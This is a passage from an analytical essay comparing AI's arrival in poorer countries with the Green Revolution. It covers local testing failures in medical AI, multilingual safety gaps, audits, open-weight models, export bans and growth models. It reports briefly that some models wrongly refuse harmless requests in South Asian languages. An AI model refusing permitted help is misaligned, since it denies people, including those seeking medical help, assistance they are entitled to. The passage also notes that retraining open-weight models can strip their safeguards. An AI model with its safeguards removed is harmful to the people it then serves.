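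On this evidence, the new seeds saved more infants than the run-off killed. Much of the harm was still avoidable, because the practices that caused it contributed little to the benefit. Safer insecticides and better training would hardly have reduced Philippine farmers' rice harvests. Farmers in Punjab had a harder choice, since the pumping that drained their groundwater also watered their crops.

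Fertiliser and electricity made the Green Revolution's seeds more productive, while training, enforcement and sensible prices limited the damage. A government could supply plenty of the inputs and neglect the safeguards. Similarly, a country can get electricity, phones and a capable AI model before it has anyone to check whether the model's advice is safe.

### Testing AI on the people who will use it

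An AI system can pass its developer's tests and still fail on patients from somewhere else. Mousa, writing in Under Development, collects several examples from medical imaging. A tuberculosis model that had done well elsewhere flagged only about a quarter of the abnormal chest X-rays in a South African screening study, though some of those X-rays may have shown diseases other than tuberculosis. The developers of a skin app reported about 70 percent accuracy on mostly light-skinned patients. In Uganda, the app's top five guesses included the right diagnosis for 17 percent of patients, and for none of those with fungal infections, the most common condition in the sample. General image models from 2025 scored below 20 percent on West African pictures of diseases such as leprosy and yaws.

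Testing the software on a few hundred local images would have revealed failures this large before anyone relied on it. Smaller faults are harder to find, as a trial in Kano, Nigeria, showed. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked 21 health workers at two clinics to write care plans for 660 patients, then revise each plan after reading a language model's comments. A doctor examined every patient separately and decided the actual treatment, so the model's advice could not hurt anyone.

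The researchers had worded the model's instructions to discourage excessive laboratory testing. Even so, the number of tests that the doctors thought unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. For three common conditions, the figures per 100 patients were:

| Condition | Tests ordered by health workers alone | With AI | Tests ordered by doctors | Patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
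| Malaria | 54.4 | 50.4 | 24.0 | 2.6 |
| Urinary tract infection | 7.6 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Anaemia | 9.1 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 10.9 |

The model led the health workers to test slightly less often for malaria and to order about five more anaemia tests per 100 patients. The share of patients whose anaemia they missed fell only from 10.0 to 9.8 percent. Anaemia was common enough to justify more tests, but the extra ones mostly went to patients who did not have it.

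Developers often rely on a human user to catch an AI system's mistakes. The Kano health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. The information they gave the model was part of the problem. Its advice improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms the doctor had noted, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's.

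The result also depended on who assessed the plans. For 59 selected patients, specialists who read the notes afterwards found errors 16 percentage points less often in the AI-assisted plans, but the doctors who had examined the same patients saw no clear improvement. This makes the good results from Penda's clinics in Nairobi less convincing, because *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* also relied on doctors who reviewed records. But Penda's tool was part of its clinicians' normal work and came with coaching, so it may really have done better than the one in Kano. The Kano trial also dates from early 2025, and a current model would probably give better advice.

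Governments face the same problem when they use AI to decide whom to help. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a system in an unnamed Latin American country that scores 3.9 million children for risk. It predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from the family, which happens to about 3 children in 1,000. The developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks high-risk cases above low-risk ones.

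The system performs less well in use than its score of 0.94 suggests. In a group of 100,000 children, the authorities would remove about 300 from their families. The system flags the 5,000 children with the highest scores, who include 219 of the 300, or 73 percent. It misses the other 81 and flags almost 4,800 children whom the authorities would not remove. Some of those 4,800 may need help anyway. However, a social worker who takes 0.94 to mean "94 percent accurate" may wrongly ignore a child the system has not flagged.

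The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, and children whose parents it had no information about, although its developers had left both groups out of the training and test data. An outside audit found all this, but the organisations that commissioned it never published the report they received in March 2020.

### Safeguards in local languages

AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, mostly using examples in English. Whether this training carries over to another language is related to, but separate from, whether the model speaks that language well. A model that misunderstands a question about a drug dose can give dangerous advice even if all its safeguards work.

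African languages are especially short of data. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) finds that they make up less than 0.5 percent of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text for training models. Of more than 2,000 African languages, it identifies 58 with enough material to rank for inclusion in safety tests. It also reports that even GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 81 percent on a set of tasks in English and averaged 67 percent in 14 African languages.

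Tests of the safeguards have given conflicting results. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment with 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, in ten languages including Bengali, Javanese and Swahili. It found that the safety gap between these languages and better-resourced ones had largely closed for frontier models but remained wide for some smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

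Two other studies are more worrying. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the internal signal that accompanies a model's refusal. Harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili usually produced less than a tenth of the signal they produced in English. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that safety judgments of the same request agreed across languages only 12.8 percent of the time. Some models missed harmful content, while others refused harmless requests, which is also a problem if someone is asking for medical help.

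These results may be compatible. Researchers can look for an internal signal only if they have the model's parameters, which usually means an open-weight model, so that study provides little evidence about the closed frontier models that did well in *ROK-FORTRESS*. The 12.8 percent may also sound worse than it is, because if all 12 languages had to agree, one odd result would count as a failure.

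The encouraging findings about frontier models are most reliable for languages with good test data. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined about 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that claims of multilingual coverage often did not hold up for individual languages. A developer who reports testing a model in Hausa may therefore have tested it much less thoroughly than one who reports testing in English. Swahili, with tens of millions of speakers, is far better placed than most African languages, so results for Swahili may not apply to the others.

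### Inspectors and incident reports

AI systems also need independent checks after people start using them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. They found no full audit in sub-Saharan Africa. In Latin America alone, researchers have identified 234 algorithms in the public sector. Britain had 524 firms selling AI assurance services, such as testing and auditing, in 2024.

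Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for an organisation that audits AI, so they have an interest in more audits. Their count may also miss unpublished work, including their own unreleased reports. Even so, the shortage is too large to be a product of how they counted, and it has more than one cause. Amnesty International had the money and expertise to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, but could not because it was refused access. Brazil's national AI plan allocates less than half a percent of its roughly $4.25 billion to oversight.

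Courts can sometimes audit how a technology is used. In Buenos Aires, campaigners sued over a facial recognition system that the city could legally use only to find fugitives. Court-appointed experts found that it had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the system was ruled unconstitutional. The lawsuit needed a law to rely on, lawyers to bring it and a judge who could order the city to open its records. Without such support, a rule may achieve as little as India's law on water pollution did. The World Bank also warns of rules that exist only on paper.

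Regulators and developers can correct a fault only if they hear about it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's team assessed a platform that gives AI farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. To make the advice accurate, its developers tested answers against prepared questions and had people review sensitive topics. But they had no plan for responding to AI incidents and no systematic defence against users who try to manipulate the model. Several organisations supplied the data, the model and the service, and it was unclear which would be responsible if bad advice ruined a crop.

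Even a good reporting system can miss most mistakes. In Kano, health workers reported model errors in 0.5 percent of cases, yet 56 percent of them said in a final survey that the model had made errors. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that they kept quiet because they had to write an explanation for each error they reported. The Philippine poisoning figures were too low for a similar reason: sick farmers had to travel to a hospital to be counted.

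### Do harmful uses need fewer local complements?

A useful AI service in a poor village needs a device, a connection, a language its users understand and often the means to act on its advice. A criminal who uses AI to defraud the villagers can work from a city abroad that already has what AI requires, and can reach them on any phone that takes calls, even one without internet access. Protecting them takes local police, bank staff who can freeze a payment, and people who recognise a scam in the local language. On this argument, AI's harms could reach poorer regions before many of its benefits do.

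The argument is strongest for attacks on computers. An attacker can reach any machine that is online, while the hospital or ministry that owns it needs someone on site to install updates, watch for intruders and restore lost files. Similarly, run-off carried fertiliser to families who had never bought any.

Poverty gives some protection, however. A clinic that keeps its records on paper has no database for a criminal to lock, and people with little money are less attractive targets for fraud. This protection shrinks as a country puts its payments, land records and hospitals online. Those steps also make AI more useful, so a government that digitises quickly without hiring security staff gains more from AI but is also more exposed to these crimes.

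Many frauds also need local help. Someone has to collect the money, often through a local bank or mobile-money account, and a convincing lie about a village chief or a tax rule takes local knowledge. AI can supply some of the language and knowledge, but not the account. Some defences can be applied remotely. A messaging company can block a scam for all its users at once, and a cloud provider can update thousands of customers' computers without the customers having to do anything.

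The claim also leaves out mistakes in well-meant uses. The unnecessary tests in Kano and the children missed in Latin America came from systems that organisations had chosen to try, and such harms grow as AI spreads. The claim is therefore right about cyber attacks and partly right about fraud, but in medicine and public services the danger comes from deploying AI without the checks it needs.

### Safeguards that travel with the model

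An optimist could reply that poorer countries do not need all these institutions, because developers build safety into the model. Someone in Malawi who uses a frontier model through its developer's website gets much the same refusals as someone in California, whether or not Malawi has an AI regulator. The developer can watch for abuse and correct a fault for every user at once. Plant breeders similarly bred insect resistance into rice, so farmers who planted the resistant varieties got protection without having to learn how to use insecticide.

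This argument is good where it applies, and the frontier results in *ROK-FORTRESS* support it, but it applies less well to open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can retrain it, which can weaken or remove the developer's safeguards, either deliberately or as a side effect of teaching the model something new. The developer cannot monitor or recall that copy.

Poorer countries have particular reasons to use small open-weight models, because these can run without a connection and local programmers can adapt them. But *ROK-FORTRESS* found the widest language gaps in small open-weight models. They may therefore need more local testing, even though they use less electricity and data, and whoever adapts them should test their safety again afterwards.

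Built-in safeguards also do little to prevent ordinary mistakes. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon can still recommend the wrong blood test. Developers in San Francisco can't know which tests a clinic in Kano can afford, or which skin diseases are common in Uganda, unless someone collects that information locally. Resistant rice had a similar limit in the Philippines, where farmers kept spraying because official advice and their own fears had not changed.

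### Who gets the strongest cyber models?

AI models can now find security flaws in widely used software, which helps whoever finds a flaw first. Some developers offer their most capable cyber models only to organisations that apply and pass checks. Few studies have measured how this restriction affects poorer countries, so the arguments for and against it have to rest mostly on reasoning.

Poorer regions gain something from restricted access to advanced AI models even if none of their own organisations has access, because the restriction also keeps the models away from many would-be attackers. A software company with access can find a flaw in a program used worldwide and send out a repair. A hospital in Malawi can then install the same repair as one in Germany. Delay in installing it is dangerous, because attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw. A hospital with old computers,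 unlicensed software or no technical staff may stay exposed for a long time.

Foreign companies are much less likely to examine software that only one country uses, such as a ministry's payroll system or a local bank's payment app, so the people who run it would have to look for flaws themselves. A three-person security team may not know it can apply for a restricted model, or may lack the certificates and references a developer asks for. If the approved defenders are mostly in rich countries, they will start with the systems that rich countries depend on.

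The restriction also delays attackers for only a limited time, because open-weight models trail the most advanced ones by some months. Poorer countries are probably still safer with it, since attackers would otherwise have the same tools immediately. But these countries can use the extra months only if they have people to find and repair the weak points. In Punjab, a farmer could lose his water without changing anything on his own land, because his neighbours had bought stronger pumps. A hospital's security can likewise get worse while its computers stay the same, because attackers have gained better tools.

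## How does AI differ from a seed, and does that help poorer regions?

A farmer who got a bag of IR8 rice in 1966 could plant it, keep some of the harvest as seed and give some to a neighbour. Someone who uses a frontier AI model normally gets only its answers, while the model stays on a company's computers.

Gollin and colleagues argue that neither an owner nor an incompetent government could do much to slow the spread of the HYVs, because public institutes bred them and gave them away, and the seeds then multiplied themselves. Because the breeders had public money, they chose problems that many countries shared over those that would have earned the most. AI companies have to earn money from their models, so they have less reason to collect speech in Twi or photographs of yaws.

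However, renting AI has advantages for poor users. The teachers in Sierra Leone who used theTeacher.AI did not have to pay for training the model, and the project could switch to a better one without visiting the schools. But the company that provides the model, or that company's government, can end the service.

### When a government cuts off access

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most powerful models. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order applied even to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*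 (2026) links the ban to cybersecurity concerns. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the ban on 30 June after a review, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

The order named only two models, so a chatbot built on an older or cheaper one would have kept working. But nearly three weeks is a long time for some uses. A farmer who gets a monsoon forecast only after sowing has lost most of its value for the year. The order hurt American customers as much as foreign ones, so American firms had a reason to want it lifted. An order that shut out only certain countries would have fewer opponents in Washington and might last longer.

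During the Green Revolution, events abroad could interrupt the supply of fertiliser but could not take away seed that farmers already had. When fertiliser prices soared in the 1970s, Indian farmers used less fertiliser but still planted more land with high-yielding varieties. By contrast, a clinic that loses its only AI model loses all the help the model provided.

### Models that anyone can download

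An open-weight model is the closest thing in AI to a seed that farmers can resow, because nobody can take back a downloaded copy. Even the best open-weight models are some months behind the most advanced models.

A delay of that length hardly matters to a school or clinic. The good results in Nigeria's after-school lessons and Penda's clinics came from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the best open-weight models are now far more capable than either. If every AI company stopped serving Africa, people there could still use a better model than those trials used, as long as somebody paid to run it.

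Running a large model takes expensive equipment. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fills 500 gigabytes of memory, many times what a good laptop has. Few schools could afford the specialised server this requires, or keep it powered.

But users can rent time on somebody else's server. Any company with the equipment can host an open-weight model, so hosts have to compete on price, and a service that loses one host can move to another. A weaker model can also be better value. Suppose an open-weight model completes 65 percent of a set of tasks and a closed one completes 85 percent, but the open one costs a tenth as much to run. Each task completed by the open model then costs about an eighth as much.

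The supply of open models may not last. The World Bank finds that their share of notable new releases has shrunk steadily since 2020, and calls this "a closing window". But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to stay widely available (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). Even if the World Bank is right, the models already released will keep working. They will fall further behind newer models, though, and people can strip out their safeguards, as the last section explained.

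Most poorer countries could not replace foreign models with frontier models of their own. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* points out that public debt leaves their governments little room for costly AI industrial policies. The World Bank advises these governments to ensure that national systems work with several providers. This protection is inexpensive, and because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, it removes much of the disadvantage of renting access to foreign models.

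### What AI can supply for itself

The new wheat could make a well worth paying for, but it could not help farmers build one. AI can provide some of what people need in order to use it. It can translate between languages, read an answer aloud to someone who can't read, and write the software that a ministry needs before it can use AI in its offices.

Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if the gain from having both is smaller than the sum of their separate gains, and *complements* if it is larger. Suppose a visit from a farm adviser raises a farmer's income by $50, an AI adviser raises it by $40, and both together raise it by $60. The AI adviser is then worth $40 to a farmer whom no human adviser visits, but only $10 to one who already gets visits. The new seed and fertiliser were complements, so the seed brought the largest gains to farmers who had the most fertiliser and other inputs.

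Whether AI favours people who are badly off therefore depends on what they lack:

| What is missing | What AI can do | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | Answer questions, read images, check a diagnosis | Surgery, or legal responsibility for a mistake |
| A shared language, or literacy | Translate, listen and speak | The judgement to tell whether advice fits |
| Programmers | Write and repair software | Someone with the authority to change how an office works |
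| Organised records | Read and sort scanned pages | Facts that nobody wrote down |
| Credit | Help a lender assess a borrower | The money |
| Power, roads and water | Help engineers plan and find faults | Cables, gravel and pumps |

AI can supply much of the knowledge on this list but hardly any of the physical goods. It could make credit easier or harder to get. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) argues that lenders, insurers and buyers who rely on AI will favour people whose income and transactions leave a digital trail. A lender may refuse a loan to a market trader who deals in cash, and without that loan she can't build a record that would help her get the next one. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't measure how often it happens. Lenders could also use AI to assess people with little paperwork, and the World Bank discusses AI as a way to expand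 access to finance.

Björkegren asks whether AI will assist knowledge workers or do their whole jobs. Fewer than 10 percent of workers in low- and middle-income countries are managers, technicians or professionals, compared with 41 percent in high-income ones. If AI made these workers a fifth more productive, it would be like adding 8 percent to the workforce in a rich country and at most 2 percent in a poorer one. AI that could do whole jobs would not require a country to have these workers already. A shopkeeper with little schooling could ask it to plan and run an advertising campaign, which would be more useful to her than help formatting a spreadsheet.

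On this argument, more autonomous AI could suit poorer countries better than today's assistants do. But Björkegren cautions that people with deep expertise would probably still have to oversee such systems, and that only the larger or richer developing countries, such as Brazil and India, may have enough of these people. He adds that more thinking doesn't always produce much. For example, he doubts that even millions of data scientists could do a great deal for smallholder farms, because other things hold those farms back.

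AI might help such farms through better seed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, notes that agricultural research is concentrated in the United States and on American crops, and that research on poor countries' crops usually costs too much to be worthwhile. If AI made breeding and testing cheaper, more of that research could become worthwhile. A cassava grower could then benefit from AI without a phone, an internet connection or any English. Breeders would still have to grow candidate varieties in fields, which takes seasons, and the farmer would still need fertiliser and a buyer for the crop.

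### Will investors build what is missing?

If AI is valuable enough, investors might pay for the power lines and networks it needs. Mousa replies, as described in the first section, that electricity itself has still not reached everyone.

As with electricity, usefulness alone is not enough to attract investment. An investor also has to be able to collect enough money from the people who benefit. In India a farmer could borrow for a tubewell, use it at once and repay the loan from the larger harvest. Farmers could not buy a canal in small parts, so governments mostly had to build canals. Mobile networks are more like tubewells, because an operator can put up one mast and sell airtime in tiny amounts.

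AI is likely to increase the supply of things its users need and can buy individually, such as phones, data and small solar panels, but it gives investors little reason to extend the grid to a village. A phone charged every day uses about 5 kilowatt-hours a year, which would earn a utility about a dollar at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Using AI takes so little power that it can spread without the grid, but its users won't buy enough electricity to pay for extending it. Data centres need far more electricity, and their owners pay for new supply, but mostly in places where the supply is already reliable.

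Some complements to AI produce nothing an investor could sell to its users. A tool that detects tumours makes a cancer ward more valuable, but the patients may be unable to pay for treatment. The government then has to fund the ward, as it had to fund most canals.

### Who keeps the gain?

Cheaper grain helped the poor so much because food took up a large share of their spending. The price of rice in North Arcot fell by 13 percent in ten years, so a family that had been spending half its income on rice would have saved 6.5 percent of its income. The price of AI of a given quality has fallen much faster, by more than 99 percent in two years. But a family that had been spending a thousandth of its income on AI would save only that thousandth if AI became free. The poor will gain from cheap AI mainly by using it for things they could never afford, such as a second opinion on a diagnosis.

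The institutes that bred the new seeds did not profit from them, but most of the profits from AI go to companies in the United States and China. The World Bank notes that the largest American companies plan to invest more than the GDP of many countries. It also finds that AI-related start-ups and exports of minerals and other supplies for AI are growing in low- and middle-income countries, but that a few firms capture most of the value.

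Users aren't necessarily worse off when profits go abroad. When the price of a service falls that far, users get a large share of the benefit, and companies that host open-weight models make it harder for any company to raise its prices again. But foreign ownership does widen the gap between countries, so a country can become richer because of AI and still fall further behind. This helps explain why *What will AI do to global inequality* can contrast the World Bank's description of AI as a "lifeline" for developing countries with the UN Development Programme's warning of "a new era of rising inequality between countries".

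The World Bank's estimates of jobs open to automation imply that poorer countries face less risk from automation but also stand to gain less from it. If AI did all these jobs at no cost and every displaced worker found an equally productive job, output would rise by 4.5 percent in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 percent in high-income ones. Real gains would be smaller, since AI costs money and many displaced workers would not find such jobs.

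These figures count only existing jobs, so they leave out jobs that might have been created later, such as those in a call centre that a company might have opened in Nairobi in 2030. Tadepalli thinks AI has ended the hope of growing rich by exporting office services, but he also thinks the success of India and the Philippines had made this path look more promising than it was for other countries. The evidence on outsourcing in the section on who uses AI is mixed, and does not yet show that this hope has ended. The new seeds slightly increased the work on each hectare, whereas many companies buy AI to employ fewer people.

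### What a delay costs

AI models improve within months, while a power line or a teacher-training college takes years to build. A ministry that designs a project around one model may find that model out of date before the first school opens. The ministry can avoid some of this waste by paying for things that any model could use, such as connections and digital records.

Fast improvement also reduces one disadvantage of starting late. A village that gets its first connection in 2032 can immediately use that year's models without having bought earlier ones. Bangladeshi farmers on shallow-flooded land had to wait until 1980 for breeders to produce a suitable seed, BR11, because earlier progress on irrigated rice had not given them one.

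But the same delay in years leaves poorer regions further behind when the leaders are moving faster. In *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* (2026), Rafael Proenca, who makes grants to speed up growth in poorer countries, compares this to cyclists reaching a downhill stretch. The leader starts down first and gets further ahead, even though the others are still only a few seconds behind.

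In Proenca's model, AI gradually raises growth in rich countries, and poorer countries get the same boost some years later. Once both have the full boost, the poorer country's income compared with what it would have been without the delay is

Income ratio = e^(−extra growth per year × years of delay)

Proenca's central case assumes a ten-year delay and an eventual growth rate of 18 percent. If normal growth is 2 percent, the poorer country misses 16 percentage points of extra growth a year during the delay. Its economy still grows a lot, but ends up e^(−1.6), or about a fifth, of the size it would have been without the delay.

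The result depends heavily on the growth rate. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect rapid progress in AI but call growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable guess. At 4.5 percent, the same ten-year delay would still cause the poorer country to lose 22 percent of the income it could have had, compared with an estimated 17 percent for a ten-year delay of the Green Revolution.

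### If AI could do most work without people

Growth of 18 percent would require machines to do almost everything, including physical work. Proenca uses a standard formula for this, in which K is the amount of machinery, L the number of workers and f the share of tasks that machines do:

Y = (K / f)^f × (L / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

If the share of tasks that machines do, f, stays fixed, doubling the machinery multiplies output by 2^f. Output rises by 32 percent if machines do 40 percent of tasks, because the number of workers limits how much the extra machines can add. It rises by 87 percent if machines do 90 percent of tasks, and doubles if they do everything. Machines could then build more machines without running short of workers. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the research and conclude that full automation would dramatically raise growth and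 reduce the share of income that goes to workers.

Proenca expects poorer countries to automate later, partly because more of their work is physical, which AI will probably automate last. They also have less money for machines, pay higher interest, and lack reliable power and experienced managers. Low wages make robots a poor investment too. In his example, a robot costs $50,000 a year and replaces a worker who earns $65,000 in Seattle or $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. The employer would save $15,000 a year in Seattle but lose $48,000 in Lilongwe.

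His model turns this into a delay:

Delay = time for the cost of machines to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

Wages in the example are 32.5 times higher in Seattle than in Lilongwe, so the cost of the robot has to halve about five more times before Lilongwe starts using it. If the cost halves every three years, that would happen about 15 years after Seattle. Acemoglu worried about this mismatch between labour-saving machines and abundant labour.

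Cheap labour normally helps a country export. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, argues that this advantage would disappear once robots in rich countries could make clothes and cars for less. Poor countries would then lose the foreign currency that pays for imported machines, contact with demanding foreign buyers, and access to a market larger than their own. Investors would also put their money where automation was growing fastest, which would raise poor countries' borrowing costs. Tadepalli fears that higher interest rates could push some governments into default well before any of the larger changes arrive.

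*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* reaches a similar result from fewer assumptions. In its model, rich and poor countries differ only in how productively they use their labour and capital, yet better robots still widen the income gap between them.

This would reverse one of the most helpful features of the Green Revolution. The new seeds made land more productive, and people in poor countries owned and worked that land. Autonomous machines would make capital more productive, and most capital belongs to people in rich countries. Proenca therefore wants firms in poor countries to acquire AI-enhanced machines of their own. Tadepalli sees some hope in this, because a country can import a machine much faster than educate a generation of workers.

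Even if a country owned the machines, most of its people might not benefit. When a country grows by employing people in textile factories, much of the new income goes to them as wages. In the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. Governments would then have to rely less on wages and more on taxes and benefits to spread income. Tadepalli trusts the United States to manage this but worries about poorer countries, where a government that no longer depended on its people's labour might stop paying for their schools.

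Proenca's forecast could be wrong in either direction. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that many poor countries never completed earlier technological revolutions, so a fixed delay is too optimistic. Proenca agrees that it probably is. He also accepts that his argument matters much less if robots do not learn to do most physical work, because poor countries, many of which have young populations, could then specialise in that work.

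### How fast can organisations change?

Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will set the pace at which it changes society. In their example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers changed how they test drugs. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor grouped AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies slowly as people and organisations adjusted to them.

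If they are right, rich countries will grow more slowly than Proenca assumes, and poorer countries will lose less from each year of delay. Poorer countries would also have more time to build what AI requires. But their offices and clinics have to change too, often with fewer managers and less money, so slow adjustment could hold them back even longer. India spent four decades raising its use of fertiliser, which suggests that a country that starts late does not catch up just because the leader slows down.

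Björkegren thinks some poorer countries might adopt AI faster than rich ones because they have fewer professions and rules for it to disrupt. A proposed law in New York state would stop chatbots from giving advice that normally requires a licensed professional. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 37 in the United States, so a Kenyan patient could gain much more from such advice. But the patient would also be less likely to be compensated if the advice was wrong.

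## What would it take to supply AI's missing complements?

Governments, development banks and AI companies already pay for some of what AI needs. Their main programmes differ in what they supply and in how much anyone knows about the results:

| Approach | What it supplies | Who pays | Cost | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 300, Africa | Electricity | Development banks, governments, private investors | About $19.5 billion committed by June 2026 | Over 50 million people connected |
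| IndiaAI Mission | Mostly cheap computing | Indian taxpayers | 104 billion rupees over five years | 20 services in use by August 2026 |
| Free subscriptions | A better model for a year or so | AI companies | Free to users at first | Many sign-ups, little evidence of benefit |
| US export packages | Chips, data centres, models and applications | Importing countries, often with American loans | Depends on the contract | Too new to judge |
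| Shared language data | Recordings, text and tests | Volunteers, donors, governments | Small, irregular grants | Data sets for dozens of African languages |

The history of farm inputs suggests judging these programmes by whether they relieve the binding constraint, adapt the technology to local conditions and plan how subsidies will end.

### Electricity, text messages and phones

Mission 300 is a joint programme of the World Bank and the African Development Bank to connect 300 million Africans to electricity by 2030. The World Bank's *Under Mission 300, A New Way of Doing Business* (2026) reports that the programme had reached more than 50 million people in 40 countries by June 2026. In Tanzania, 7.5 million people gained electricity, at five times the earlier yearly pace.

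This count overstates what the programme itself has added. According to Xinhua's *Over 50 mln Africans connected to electricity under continental power access program* (2026), the count starts in July 2023 and includes projects that the banks approved before the programme existed. The banks say that large power projects take years, so new ones alone could not meet the 2030 goal. Even with the older projects included, an average of about 17 million people a year have gained electricity so far. Reaching 300 million by the end of 2030 would now take about 55 million a year.

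The World Bank (2026) presents Mission 300 as groundwork for AI. AI alone could hardly justify a new electricity line, but the line would also power lights, vaccine fridges and irrigation pumps, so electrification is a safe investment even if AI disappoints. Mission 300 also supports people far from the grid, for example through Zafiri, a $176 million fund for off-grid energy companies (*World Bank and AfDB Expand Power Investment Program*, 2026).

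Many people already have a signal and some way to charge a phone, but can't afford a smartphone or data. Governments can lower these costs without building infrastructure. When Kenya removed its 16 percent value added tax on mobile handsets, purchases more than tripled, according to the World Bank. Handsets were also getting cheaper worldwide, so the tax cut probably explains only part of the rise.

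Text messages are an even better target. A chatbot can answer by text on the most basic phone, without an internet connection. But operators can charge as much for one text as for 58,775 messages of similar size sent over mobile data, according to a Center for Global Development article. The network and the phones are already there, so price is the binding constraint. A regulator could press operators to lower it, or a health ministry could negotiate a bulk rate for one service. Operators would lose some revenue, but the government would not have to start a subsidy that could be hard to end.

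### Adopt, adapt, then advance

The World Bank advises poorer countries to first *adopt* existing AI tools, then *adapt* them to local languages, laws and needs, and only later *advance* the technology by building frontier models. Each step takes more money and skill than the one before. The Bank expects five American companies to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, so hardly any country can afford the last step. The Bank expects most of the benefit to come from adapting.

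Adapting AI also spreads it, as adapting rice did in Bangladesh, so the two steps need not follow a strict order. A chatbot that speaks Hausa well will attract Hausa speakers who had no use for an English one.

The World Bank argues that countries accumulate skills while using other people's models, so they could eventually learn to build their own. Malaysia spent decades assembling and manufacturing chips before a Malaysian company launched the country's first locally designed 7-nanometre chip in 2025.

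On the Center for Global Development's blog in November 2026, David Grigorian made a financial case for concentrating on adoption. He argued that governments lack the money for AI industrial policies and often measure the full cost of these policies poorly. He would rather they improved governance and the conditions for businesses to use AI. Sirimanne and Tesfachew, in *How developing countries can make the most of AI*, add that in many developing economies up to 80 percent of public spending goes on wages and debt service. If such a government spends 20 percent of GDP, it has about 4 percent of GDP left for everything else, so a data centre would have to compete for funding with medicines, textbooks and roads.

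Some evidence suggests that cheap help with adoption works. The World Bank reports on workshops that showed young businesses how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Firms that took part found 44 percent more uses for AI, completed 12 percent more tasks and nearly doubled their revenue. These were ambitious firms in a global training programme, so a market trader might gain much less, and a few big successes could account for much of the extra revenue. Still, workshops address the lack of knowledge that keeps many firms from using AI.

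Proenca calls for firms in poor countries to own AI-enhanced machines. He starts from what makes an individual firm invest, such as its access to credit and customers, so his advice doesn't amount to a case for national AI champions. It overlaps with Grigorian's advice more than it first appears to.

### India's subsidised chips

India has put much of its AI budget into computing. In March 2024, the Cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. Private companies install GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and the government pays part of the cost when start-ups and researchers rent them. Sahdev (2026) reports in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that the scheme had brought in more than 38,000 GPUs and that users paid about 65 rupees an hour. Suppliers' lowest bids averaged about 115 rupees, so the government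 covered roughly two-fifths of the price.

ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that by August 2026 officials had chosen 20 Indian models to support and approved 9.3 million hours of GPU time for 237 projects. The Mission had also produced 62 prototypes and 20 services in use. These figures don't show whether any of the services helped the people who used them.

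Many of the chips also appear to have been idle. Running day and night, 38,000 GPUs would use up 9.3 million hours in about ten days. Actual use was probably higher, since the total may leave out time given to the largest model builders, and some of the chips may not have been running yet. But Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government now plans to let the suppliers sell spare GPU time abroad.

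Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI builders had funding but were struggling to get chips, memory and power. Both reports could be true if companies need newer chips than the scheme offers, or need them sooner than officials can approve an application. In that case, buying more of the same chips would do little to help.

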